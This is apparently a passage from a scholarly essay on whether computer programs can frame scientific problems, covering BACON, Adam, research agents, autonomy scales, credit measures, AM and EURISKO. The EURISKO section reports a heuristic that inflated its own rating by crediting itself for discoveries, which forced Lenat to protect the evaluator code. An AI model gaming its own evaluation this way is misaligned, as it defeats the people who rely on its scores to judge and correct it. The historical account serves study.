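A more radical claim came in the 1980s from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, whose 1976 book is credited by The MIT Press Reader with the first description of problem finding as a creative process. He thought that finding and solving a problem might call for different and even opposite ways of thinking. In his side of a 1988 exchange with Simon, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), he held that "the unique property of scientific discovery is problem finding, not problem solving". Discoverers have to solve problems too, but in his view more creative scientists differ from less creative ones in how they formulate the problem.

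He objected that BACON found regularities only in data that its programmers already knew to be regular, and that it could describe them only because the programmers had given it the means. He wrote that a reasonably bright high-school student with the same information would eventually find the laws too, and that nobody would call the student creative. Two years later, Qin and Simon's experiment with Kepler's numbers gave some support to the claim that a student could find the laws, although their subjects were older than high-school students.

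Simon replied by accusing him of "glorifying unreason". Simon maintained that creativity, including the discovery of new problems, is "problem solving of a normal kind". When Hans Krebs took up a new academic post, designing a research programme "was the problem he had to solve". Krebs followed an ordinary rule of thumb by using an advantage he had over other researchers, and Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, followed another by staying alert for anything that violated his expectations. Simon also saw no reason to think that anyone had doubted the importance of motivation.

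Csikszentmihalyi answered that every academic who wants tenure faces Krebs's problem, and few solve it creatively. Thousands of researchers presumably knew the same rules of thumb as Fleming, but Fleming was the one who bothered to inspect some leftover dishes. Csikszentmihalyi thought that curiosity, feeling and motivation explained the difference, and he found nothing like them in Simon's programs. A program would come closer to creativity, he wrote, if it developed its own heuristics, carried structure from one field to another, ranked problems by interest and importance, and could refuse a problem.

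The question about Fleming is a good one, but Csikszentmihalyi had little evidence for his answer, and he conceded that hard evidence about the two ways of thinking was scarce. To do what Fleming did, a program would need some way to decide that an old dish deserves a look, but it isn't clear that it would need feelings. AM made simple decisions of this kind using ratings of interest, although Lenat wrote them.

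Simon and Csikszentmihalyi agreed more about the value of a good question than their tone suggests. Liu (1996) points out that Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had suggested decades earlier that "perhaps the real creativity lies in the problem selection". Their example was Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. It worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, conjectured other statements that would help, and tried to prove those. Liu replies that these subproblems are only parts of a problem that somebody else set. Csikszentmihalyi wanted a program to notice that there was a question at all, as Newton supposedly did about gravity when the apple fell.

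Csikszentmihalyi also made an argument that doesn't depend on finding problems. A forger who copies a Rembrandt so well that nobody can tell the two canvases apart may be as skilled as Rembrandt, but is not as creative, because Rembrandt's innovations were new when he made them and changed what painters did afterwards. By the same reasoning, a program that derives Kepler's law in the twentieth century has not done what Kepler did. This is a fair point about rediscovery, but it doesn't apply to Adam's 12 results, which were new.

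### Normal and revolutionary science

Adam renewed the dispute. In June 2009 two physicists, P. W. Anderson and E. Abrahams, wrote to the journal *Science* that Adam's builders were "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". They relied on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which works within an accepted framework, and revolutionary science, which replaces the framework. Thirteen members of Adam's team replied in August in *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009). By their account, the physicists thought that machines might do normal science, which adds little to knowledge, but would never do revolutionary science, because there is no possible mechanism for it.

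Byrne and colleagues answer that the low opinion of normal science dismisses most of what scientists do, "and must surely be wrong". They agree that nobody could automate revolutionary science in 2009, but argue that a critic's failure to imagine a mechanism does not prove that there is none. They propose gradual improvement as the mechanism, as in chess, and King still expects this. They also object that Anderson and Abrahams overlooked revolutions that people and machines might make together.

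Adam's team has the stronger argument about the word "never", but chess is a poor guide to framing, because some of what Darwin and Newton did was closer to inventing a game than playing one. Beginners and world champions play chess on the same board, by the same rules, for the same checkmate, so programs could progress from beginner to champion level without ever choosing a game.

Battleday and Gershman also reject the distinction, because they think normal science requires people to formulate problems too. First-year graduate students, for example, have to choose a topic. Anderson and Abrahams therefore accepted that machines could do a kind of science that Battleday and Gershman think no machine could do in 2024. Battleday and Gershman's version of the view is more demanding, and also easier to test, because new research topics are far more common than scientific revolutions.

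### The case against autonomous research agents

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent statement of the view. It concerns research agents, which it calls AI scientists. These are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with additions such as literature search, software tools, memory and other models that act as critics. Bisht and colleagues accept that such agents are already useful as co-scientists, but deny that current designs suit autonomous work in the natural sciences, where an agent would have to manage the whole cycle from choosing a problem to interpreting the results. Their running example is the search for a solid material that conducts lithium ions well enough to replace the liquid in a battery.

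Bisht and colleagues come closest to Chalmers and colleagues when they discuss the choice of problem. The program MatterGen can propose inorganic materials with almost any property a user specifies, but people have to decide whether batteries most need a better conductor, a more stable material or one that factories can make cheaply. Bisht and colleagues add that AI distorts this choice by drawing researchers towards whatever is easy to measure, an error known as the McNamara fallacy. They cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied as a group shrank by 4.63 percent. If that is right, people who use AI still frame the problems, but they frame a somewhat narrower set.

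They also argue that models learn from publications, which leave out much of what experimenters know. Papers rarely mention that a recipe fails in most laboratories, or that several groups tried a material and gave up. Records of such failures can be valuable. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals, and it chose conditions for new ones better than experienced chemists did.

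Bisht and colleagues also worry that a model will dismiss results that contradict the literature. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a pattern with five-fold symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded it. But many of Shechtman's colleagues rejected the finding for years, so the example does not clearly distinguish machines from people.

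Another reason is that developers finish a model by adjusting its answers towards those that human raters prefer, which Bisht and colleagues argue pulls hypotheses towards the consensus. They tested for convergence with 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 102 papers on materials science and biology and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each one. They then turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different providers had 0.64. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

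So asking more models adds little variety. The cause is less certain. Models that learn from much the same text might converge even without raters' influence, and Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with their explanation. The figures also compare models only with one another. Ten specialists who had just read the same paper might well suggest the same few follow-ups, and without knowing how often they would, it is hard to judge how low 3.6 is.

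The remaining reason is that agents often ignore evidence. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent. This matters for framing because Lavoisier and Maxwell kept reformulating their problems when something did not fit. In the same study, the underlying model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the tools and routines around it for 1.5 percent. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better tools and routines will not fix the failures. But given the same figures, a better model might help a good deal, which fits less well with their claim that scale is not the answer.

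Their proposed remedies are mostly changes in how people train and use agents:

- Train models on public reviews of papers and especially of research proposals, since these show experts judging a question before anyone knows the answer.
- Require agents to register each hypothesis in a public archive before testing it. This would discourage selective reporting and build up a record of failures.
- Record what publications leave out, for example with failed experiments and annotated videos of laboratory work.
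- Change the training on human preferences so that models keep the full range of experts' opinions.
- Use scientific simulators to check a model's reasoning during training.
- Give agents a lasting record of what they believe and how strongly, which they update after every result and extend with new hypotheses when a result is anomalous.
- Choose where to apply AI by what science needs, not by what the tools do well.

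The proposal about reviews is a partial concession to Simon, because it assumes that a model can learn to judge problems from enough examples of good judgement. That assumption is close to his account of insight as recognition.

Bisht and colleagues also exempt mathematics from their objection to claims of autonomy, because a proof checker can confirm a proof or locate its error within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months. But a proof checker does not test whether a theorem was worth proving. If choosing the question were the decisive part of discovery, mathematics would deserve no exemption. Much of their case is about how slow and expensive it is to correct mistakes through physical experiments, which affects how long an agent can work alone more than it affects who framed the problem.

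### Whether working scientists would pass

Applied strictly, the view would deny most scientists credit for a discovery. Very few people have done anything like what Lavoisier did, and a doctoral student who receives a question, a method and a data set from a supervisor has almost as much of the problem framed in advance as STAHLp did. The critics disagree about students. Battleday and Gershman say that graduate students regularly achieve modest conceptual breakthroughs. Csikszentmihalyi says that they arrive with 17 years of practice at solving problems, and that few ever find an important or even interesting new problem for a thesis. Neither side gives figures. If Csikszentmihalyi is right, the view excludes most trained researchers as well as machines.

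If Battleday and Gershman are right, the standard is low enough that some programs may already meet it. They describe the AI Scientist, a 2024 system, as arguably the first to address the hard problem. People gave it the code for a small machine-learning model, a few suggestions and the goal of reducing the model's errors. It proposed changes, searched the internet to see whether they were new, tried several, and wrote and reviewed a paper about each one that ran. Most of its ideas added a component or split a processing step in two, and many student projects are no more ambitious.

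Bisht and colleagues discuss a related objection, that human scientists are also biased and often wrong. They reply that the right comparison is with science as a whole, where peer review, replication and damage to reputations correct individual mistakes. This reply is sensible about reliability but less helpful about credit. Reviewers can correct a paper whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a comparison with all of science leaves out what any one scientist contributed.

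AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for the view. Battleday and Gershman attribute part of its success to a new formulation of the problem. The original problem was to explain how a chain of amino acids folds, step by step. AlphaFold's designers asked only for the final shape, which let them use large amounts of sequence data. But Bisht and colleagues describe the problem as one that had been formally stated for fifty years. On their description, DeepMind's staff inherited the framing much as Adam did. If a problem stays unsolved for fifty years after people state it clearly, that is good evidence that stating it was not the decisive step.

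### Whether anyone can recognise formulation in advance

The view needs a test that people can agree on beforehand, because otherwise a critic can dismiss any machine success as "mere problem solving" after it happens. Battleday and Gershman's two parts of formulation offer a start. Before a run, an observer can list the phenomena and constraints that people supplied, and afterwards check whether the program improved them. STAHLp changed neither. BACON.4 made a small change by adding specific heat to the variables. KEKADA moved from ornithine to glutamic acid, and SAGA's outer loop changes its own objectives. By this test, formulation is a matter of degree, and programs have done a little of it since the 1980s.

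Csikszentmihalyi objected that BACON could describe regularities only because people had given it the means. That objection is no use as a test, because it would apply to any program and to anyone who went to school. His list of abilities that a creative program would need is a better test, because he wrote it down in advance. By the time he wrote it, EURISKO was already searching for new heuristics, and the Structure-Mapping Engine was matching structures across different subjects. Yet in 1992 Chalmers and colleagues criticised the Structure-Mapping Engine, like BACON, because people had coded its representations by hand. They were different critics, so they were not contradicting themselves, but a builder who had worked through Csikszentmihalyi's list would still not have satisfied them.

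Sometimes the framing comes after the research. Csikszentmihalyi cites the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who argues that Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in the 1860s were not contributions to genetics at the time, even in Mendel's own mind. In 1900 William Bateson and other biologists were looking for a mechanism to explain why some traits do not vary smoothly, and they recognised one in Mendel's results. Most people still credit Mendel with the discovery, but if Brannigan is right, the question that made his work important came from other people a generation later, so no test in the 1860s could have identified it.

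## The view that autonomy is shared and can be measured

Critics of BACON complained about how much its builders had helped it. Langley, who wrote the program, later recommended such help. Langley's *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (1998) identified five steps at which developers or users can influence a discovery program's output, and called their intervention the best way to use the software. A longer version, *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery*, followed in 2000.

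On this view, people and programs both contribute to a discovery, and the useful question is which of them did what. Researchers can answer it without first settling whether framing a problem is another search, as Simon thought, or the decisive part of the work, as his critics thought. Measuring autonomy this way requires a list of contributions and a way to weigh them, and the view's supporters have made more progress on the list.

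### Langley's five steps

The steps follow the order of a project:

- Problem formulation. The developer decides what kind of result to look for, such as a taxonomy, a numerical law or a chain of chemical reactions, and which phenomena it should cover.
- Representation. Besides the variables and the language, this includes any background knowledge the program will use.
- Data preparation. Scientific data often have gaps, errors and outliers, which people correct or remove before the run.
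- Control of the algorithm. Users set parameters, such as how much noise to tolerate, and with some programs they also steer the search by rejecting poor candidates.
- Filtering and interpretation. Somebody picks the interesting results out of the output, restates them in terms that scientists use and works out why they matter.

Two of these steps are easy to miss because they look routine. BACON.1's tolerance, which determined whether Jupiter's moons counted as obeying Kepler's law, is the kind of parameter Langley had in mind. The list leaves out the choice of research area because Langley assumes a scientist who already has a subject and wants help with it.

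He recommended intervention for a practical reason. If the aim is new knowledge, who gets the credit matters little, and a person who can improve the result at any of the five steps should do so. In *Computational Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (2007), whose opening chapter they wrote with Langley, Džeroski and Todorovski add that few scientists want computers to replace them. They call for interactive systems in which the user plays at least an equal part, and admit that no chapter of their book describes one.

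### Seven discoveries

Langley supported his advice with seven new findings published in the scientific literature and described what people had contributed to each. The findings concerned types of stars, chemicals that cause cancer, chemicals that cause mutations, slags from smelting metals, graph theory, the growth of phytoplankton, and the steps of catalytic reactions.

Classifying stars is a good example of how people and programs divide the work. Cheeseman, Goebel and colleagues (1989), in *Automatic classification of spectra from the Infrared Astronomical Satellite*, used AutoClass, a program that sorts items into groups without a prior list of groups. It produced 77 classes from the infrared spectra of 5,425 sources, then sorted these into nine larger ones. Each spectrum consisted of 93 measurements of intensity. People rescaled the spectra to remove differences in total brightness,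 since otherwise the program might have grouped the stars by brightness. Some of the resulting classes corresponded to known types of star. Others matched what astronomers expected from processes they were already studying, which only an astronomer could have noticed.

In the mathematical case, the program produced more of the questions. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposes inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One of its conjectures is that the average distance between two points, counted in lines, is never greater than the size of the largest set of points in which no two are joined. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. Fajtlowicz had chosen the area and supplied the properties, but the program produced the specific statement that Chung proved.

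In the chemical cases, the program did more of the searching and people set more of the constraints. *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) describes how King, long before his 2009 results with Adam, used a learning program on 230 nitro compounds to find which structures cause mutations. It produced readable rules, such as one about a carbon atom attached in a particular way to a six-membered ring. Another program, MECHEM, by Raúl Valdés-Pérez, lists the series of steps by which given chemicals could turn into given products. It searches exhaustively within limits that the user can set, and favors pathways with few steps and few substances. Chemists later experimentally tested 41 computer-generated mechanisms for one reaction of phenylacetylene.

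Valdés-Pérez reviewed his own group's discoveries and found that each had relied on a new representation of the task. MECHEM could work through possible mechanisms in order because somebody had first found a way to write a mechanism as a short combination of simple steps. This is strong evidence for the view of Chalmers and colleagues, especially because it comes from someone who builds discovery programs. It also fits Langley's view, because a chemist who had only the representation would still have had to search many pathways to find the answer.

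Džeroski and Todorovski regard the results of the 1990s as a direct reply to critics who had asked for new knowledge instead of rediscoveries. Like Adam's, those results answer that criticism but not the complaint about framing, since people worked on every case Langley describes. Because Langley collected successes, his cases show that people and programs can make discoveries together, but not which of the five steps mattered most. Showing that would require projects that left out a step and failed.

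### Removing parts of a program

One way to measure a contribution is to remove it and see what is lost. In *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) turned this idea into formulas for detecting fine-tuning, which means building a program to produce particular results its builders already have in mind.

They call the known results that guided the builders the inspiring set, I. The input knowledge, K, is everything the builders and users put in, including rules, starting concepts, settings and data. V is the set of valuable results that the program actually produces with K, as judged by people. It has two parts:

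- R = V ∩ I, the re-inventions, which are valuable results that were in the inspiring set.
- C = V − I, the creative set, which are valuable results that were not.

Now remove some part of the input, K′, and run the program again. The valuable results that disappear form the dependency set of that part, D. If D contains re-inventions and nothing new, the part is fine-tuned. If D contains at least one new result, the degree of fine-tuning is a ratio:

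ft(K′) = |D ∩ R| / |D ∩ C|

The vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. A value above 1 means that the part contributes more old results than new ones. Here is an invented program with three rules:

| Rule removed | Known results lost | New results lost | ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | fine-tuned |

Colton and colleagues offer two scores for a whole program. The first, m₁, is the fraction of the input that belongs to some fine-tuned part, excluding parts padded with items that make no difference. In the example only rule C qualifies, so m₁ is 1/3. The second, m₂, is the highest value of ft for any part, including parts with several rules. If the losses add up, removing A and C together loses four known results and one new one, so m₂ is 4. A program counts as fine-tuned to some extent if m₁ is above 0 or m₂ is above 1.

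Colton and colleagues' main example of good practice is Colton's program HR, which invents mathematical concepts by applying seven general rules to a few starting ones. Colton added each rule so that HR could reach some known concept. He added one, for example, so that HR could find elements in group theory that are their own inverses. The same rule led HR to the square numbers in number theory, and all seven rules helped to form concepts that were new to the team. So a rule can be added to reach a known result without being fine-tuned to it. By contrast, the team expects AM to score above 1 on m₂.

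They also argue that replacing a narrow rule with a more general one never makes a program more fine-tuned, provided the new rule keeps all the valuable results of the old one and adds others. This doesn't follow from their formula. If the old rule accounts for one known result and two new ones, and the general rule adds four more known results and nothing new, the ratio of known to new results rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The conclusion holds if the extra results are all new, which may well have been true of HR, where one general rule replaced two narrower ones.

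The formulas can also give a rough score to earlier and later programs. If K′ is the whole input, D is everything valuable that the program produces. BACON.1's law was in its inspiring set, so the program counts as fine-tuned, although Colton and colleagues defend the BACON programs as simulations that suggest general methods. Adam confirmed seven known hypotheses and 12 new ones. Even if its builders had all seven in mind, the ratio for the whole system would be 7/12, or about 0.58, which is below 1.

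Adam's good score shows that the measure leaves out who framed the problem. The formulas compare answers with answers, so the framing that King's team supplied does not count against Adam. A program can therefore be free of fine-tuning even when people decide everything it should investigate.

The approach is also hard to apply. Colton and colleagues acknowledge that an inspiring set is difficult to reconstruct afterwards, and they see their measures mainly as a guide for people who are still writing a program and can keep a record. Finding m₂ exactly means trying every combination of parts. HR's seven rules have 127 combinations, which is manageable, but AM's 242 heuristics have more than 10⁷². For a language model, much of the input is training text, and properly removing some of it means retraining the model.

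### Scales of autonomy

Scales of autonomy avoid these calculations by describing who does what. King proposed one in August 2026 with six levels, from 0 to 5. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, proposed another for mathematics and machine learning, with levels from 0 to 4. The two do not line up exactly, but a rough comparison is possible:

| King's level | Who settles the question | Nearest level in Zimmer and colleagues |
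|---|---|---|
| 0: ordinary tool | People | 0: no AI |
| 1: one bounded task | People | 1 and 2: chatbot, or generator of code and text |
| 2: several linked tasks, with repeated human intervention | People | 3: agent that carries out one assigned task after another |
| 3: closed loop of experiments and analysis | People | 4: agent that follows a research plan |
| 4: research programme | People choose the domain, the system forms subsidiary questions | 4, in part |
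| 5: open-ended science | The system | None |

On King's scale, the move from pursuing an aim to choosing one takes two stages. At Level 3, a system selects and runs experiments to answer a question that people have set. At Level 4, it can formulate smaller questions that serve a broad human goal, but it identifies important problems for itself only at Level 5. King writes that present systems rarely decide independently which problems are important.

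The scale of Zimmer and colleagues stops before that last step. At their top level, the researcher provides an idea and a plan that lists goals, measures of success, constraints and approaches that have already failed. The agent then runs experiments, analyses them and revises the plan, in one case for over 20 hours without intervention. Because the agent can expand the plan, it may reach some questions that the researcher did not write down, so this level partly overlaps with King's Level 4. The researcher must still check the work, confirm that it is original and decide what to publish. Zimmer and colleagues designed the scale for people choosing how to use an agent, so they had little reason to include a level at which nobody directs it.

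They also mention Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that resolved, with minimal human intervention, several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Because the problems were already stated, this is work within a predefined question on King's scale, however difficult the mathematics. In 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers proposed their own levels for mathematics, which grade the autonomy of the work separately from the novelty of the result.

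King similarly insists that people report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. A Level 3 system may make an important discovery, and a Level 5 system may produce work that is trivial or wrong. This separation is sensible and removes a common confusion from the dispute, because an impressive result is evidence of what a system can do but does not by itself raise the level of autonomy at which it worked.

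Systems that are advanced in one respect and limited in another are hard to place on a single ladder. KEKADA's move from ornithine to glutamic acid belongs to Level 4, but its reliance on people to type in results belongs to Level 2. Adam ran its own experiments and always worked on the same form of question, so it fits Level 3 well. Ranking either system above the other would hide the fact that each had a freedom the other lacked.

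A profile with a separate entry for each kind of work handles such cases better. Langley comes close to this in his 2024 paper, which divides discovery into eight abilities, including forming taxonomies, finding numerical laws, inferring causes and designing experiments. Designers can automate each ability fully or partly, or leave it to people. Langley suggests that they consider how hard the ability is to automate, how much effort it would take a person and what scientists prefer, and that they revisit the choice as methods improve. But he leaves out problem formulation, the ability that the critics care about most.

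*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by a team at two research institutions in Zhongguancun, gives a practical example of a profile. The team trained a language model with about 7.4 billion parameters from scratch and used AI agents throughout, for tasks that included running the computer cluster, preparing data and carrying out quick tests. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy on a five-level scale, giving 99 ratings. They rated it higher for experiments, monitoring and deployment, and lower for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement.

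The pattern fits the second view, since the agents had more freedom in carrying out the work than in deciding what to build. But the nine raters were judging their own project. They could easily have overlooked times when an agent's suggestion changed their minds about the design, or when their own instructions had already determined what an experiment would be. A team that worked differently might also have given its agents more say in the architecture.

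Better records would make such judgements less dependent on memory. King proposes that every scientific claim from an AI scientist should carry a machine-readable record of the hypothesis, the evidence, the reasons for choosing each experiment and the resulting changes in the system's beliefs. The record should also distinguish human contributions from the machine's. Someone could then count how many decisions each made. But a simple count would treat choosing a research question and choosing a test-tube size as equal, so the decisions would still need to be weighted.

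### A calculation in bits

Lenat once divided the credit for one of EURISKO's successes 60 to 40 between himself and the program. Information theory seems to offer a way to calculate such a figure. It measures a choice by how much uncertainty the choice removes, so picking one of N equally likely options removes log₂ N bits. A choice between two such options removes one bit, and a choice among four removes two.

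Suppose, using invented numbers, that an astronomer could have recorded 40 quantities for each planet, such as brightness, colour and distance from the Sun. There are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 ways to choose two of them, so a person who picks distance (D) and orbital period (P) removes log₂ 780 = 9.6 bits. The program then searches formulas of the form DᵃPᵇ, where a and b are whole numbers from −3 to 3, for one that is constant. There are 7 × 7 = 49 of these formulas, and Kepler's law is the one with a = 3 and b = −2. Finding it removes log₂ 49 = 5.6 bits. The person has supplied about 63 percent of the 15.2 bits in total, and the program 37 percent.

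The calculation has some merit because it puts the choice of columns and the search for a formula on one scale, and its result changes in the right direction when the work is divided differently. If the astronomer gave the program all 40 columns and it picked out the two that mattered, 9.6 bits would move from the person to the program. A small shift of this kind happened when BACON.3 became able to ignore irrelevant variables.

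But the result depends heavily on the number 40, which is an assumption. With 10 recordable quantities there are 45 pairs, the choice of columns accounts for 5.5 bits, and the person's and the program's shares are almost equal. With 400 quantities there are 79,800 pairs and 16.3 bits, and the program's share drops to about a quarter. Nobody can say which number is right for an astronomer in 1619, because there is no complete list of the things a person might have thought of measuring, and writing one would already be part of framing the problem.

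The figure of 49 is also open to question, even though anyone can count the formulas, because many of them express the same law. If D³/P² is constant, then so is P²/D³. The formula with both exponents equal to zero always equals 1, so it expresses no law. Removing that formula and the repeats leaves 16 different laws and reduces the program's contribution from 5.6 bits to 4.

The assumption that all options are equally likely causes a stranger problem. Suppose an astronomer believes that the Sun drives the planets, and this belief gives the right pair of columns a probability of one in four before any calculation. Choosing that pair then removes only 2 bits of uncertainty, so the astronomer would get less credit than one who picked it at random, despite having the better theory. Counting the bits that went into the theory as well would require a list of all the theories the astronomer might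 have held.

Bits also do not measure difficulty. A lock with three dials has 1,000 settings, or about 10 bits, and a thief can try them all in under an hour. Whether a mathematical conjecture is true is a single bit, but mathematicians have worked on some conjectures for centuries.

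## How much of the answer was already in the program

A program is easier to examine than an astronomer's options because its code and data are finite. An investigator can take a famous result, trace the run backwards and see what people had prepared at each step. Researchers have done this for AM, EURISKO and BACON, and for a later equation finder called Eureqa. Language models need a different method because most of what people put into them is text, far too much to read.

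### AM's route to the prime numbers

Lenat (1976), in *AM*, describes what the program had at the start besides its heuristics: definitions of 115 simple concepts, such as equality and deletion. Each concept was a kind of form with about 25 headings, including examples, generalisations and worth, and most of the headings were blank. Everything AM did was an attempt to fill in a blank. New concepts emerged along the way, each with blanks of its own. Lenat had told the program nothing about numbers, but it reached them, and then the primes, as follows:

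| Concept reached | What AM did | What Lenat had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | Found very few equal pairs, so it loosened the test for equality | A definition of equality, and advice to loosen a test that hardly anything passes |
| Numbers | Replaced every item in a collection with the symbol T, so that collections of the same length became identical | A rule called CANONIZE and, afterwards, the name "Numbers" |
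| Multiplication | Restricted operations on collections to these new objects | The starting operations, and advice to try restricting them |
| Divisors | Took the inverse of multiplication | Advice to consider the inverse of any interesting function |
| Primes | Picked out the numbers with very few divisors | Advice to look at extreme cases |

None of these rules mentions primes, and most of the advice is what a mathematics teacher might give. But *Evaluating AM* (1978) acknowledges that the heuristics came from mathematicians and are "like compiled hindsight", and that a builder who knows a result may unconsciously write rules that lead to it. At least one result suggests that Lenat did not write the advice about extremes this way. The advice also led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, which has more than any smaller number. That idea was new to Lenat, who later learned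 that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915.

The step to numbers looks much less general. Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, reports in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM used the rule CANONIZE only once. The rule recognised a handful of ways to group collections, all based on simple changes to a list, and it could do nothing further with its output, which was collections of Ts. People see the number five in a row of five Ts, and Haase points out that Lenat made this connection when he named the concept. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, also attaches little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM already had bags, collections in which the same item can occur several times, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

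Under Colton and colleagues' formulas, CANONIZE would still not be wholly fine-tuned, because without it AM would also fail to find the numbers with many divisors, which Lenat had not thought of.

Of the roughly 200 new concepts AM produced, *Evaluating AM* counts 130 as acceptable, meaning a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those as significant. The other 70 or so were bad, such as an operation that checked whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third thing. AM's ratings separated good concepts from bad fairly well, and it spent about half as many tasks on the bad ones as on the acceptable ones.

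AM's discoveries depended heavily on the task ratings, which Lenat had designed. When he made AM choose at random among its twenty top-rated tasks, it made interesting discoveries about three times more slowly. When it chose at random from the whole list, it got lost. Nobody guided AM during the runs that produced the published discoveries, but its best ideas needed a person to develop them fully. Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* leaves both AM and EURISKO out of a survey of programs that have added to mathematics.

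### Why small changes to Lisp made mathematics

Outsiders found it hard to check how AM worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it to illustrate a wider problem in AI research, where people built impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs contained. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance, and had to guess how parts of Lenat's written account matched the code.

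Lenat replied that their guesses were right, conceded some sloppiness and agreed with their general point. The thesis presented 243 separate rules, for instance, but the code had about 150 larger pieces, because Lenat had often combined several rules for the same job into one block. He maintained that the main loop worked as he had described, and that the obscure low-level parts contained knowledge about writing programs rather than about mathematics. This knowledge about writing programs turned out to explain much of AM's success.

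In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that the way AM represented concepts was crucial to its apparent success. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets checked that the thing was a set and that every element of it was also a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" in this code and get a test for lists of lists, which is a sensible new concept, without needing to understand either one.

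Testing for equality shows the same effect more strikingly. A standard test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items, then applies the same test to the rest of each list, until both run out. If a program deletes the comparison of first items, the remaining code checks only whether the lists run out together. This small deletion turns a test for equality into a test for equal length, which is most of the way to the idea of number.

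AM was really searching a space of short Lisp programs, where useful mathematical ideas lie close together. With this in mind, Lenat wrote that "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked" and gave McCarthy and Church some of the credit. This also explains AM's decline. As it built concepts on top of concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to code that long seldom produce anything meaningful.

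Like MECHEM, AM therefore supports what Chalmers and colleagues say about representation. But it is harder to say that AM's answer was built in, since McCarthy did not design Lisp to lead anyone to the primes. Lisp gave AM an advantage similar to the one that people who learn modern algebraic notation have over those who had to write equations in words.

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure of AI" because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. That seems too harsh, because Lenat and Brown's explanation and Haase's partial rebuilding were follow-up studies, and few programs of the 1970s had any.

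### EURISKO and the language of heuristics

AM's heuristics never changed, so it had to keep using rules meant for sets as it moved into new areas. Lenat tried letting the program revise its heuristics the way it revised concepts, but he reports that the results were terrible "time after time". Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some of them more than a page of Lisp, and a small change almost always broke something.

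The solution took about six years. Lenat split the two big parts into dozens of smaller ones with narrow purposes, such as one that only prints a message at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes started to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO took over some of this work and defined one new kind of part for about every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat had diagnosed the problem and redesigned the language, so people had again made the discoveries easier to reach before the program made them.

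The new language did not help much in mathematics. Starting from about 200 concepts, EURISKO examined a thousand more in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that mathematicians had already explored these fields thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's knowledge too traditionally.

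Lenat also found that he could not let EURISKO alter its own evaluator. One new heuristic soon reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Ordinary safeguards could not prevent this, because the rules could rewrite those too. Lenat therefore put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. EURISKO had formal control over almost every part of its own search, and Lenat had to remove some of that control to get useful results.

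### The Traveller fleet

EURISKO's best-known success came in the war game Traveller. Each entrant in a national tournament had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most battles were tactically simple, so the design of the fleet usually decided the winner. Each ship had about 50 parameters with ten possible values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship.

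Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large, well-armed ships and operators that changed the number, size, armour and weapons of the ships. EURISKO created variations of the fleet, simulated battles between them and looked for rules that explained why the winner won. This took 1,300 hours of processor time. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked.

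EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 ships destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange and lost 5. After two exchanges, the enemy had 11 ships left and EURISKO had 70.

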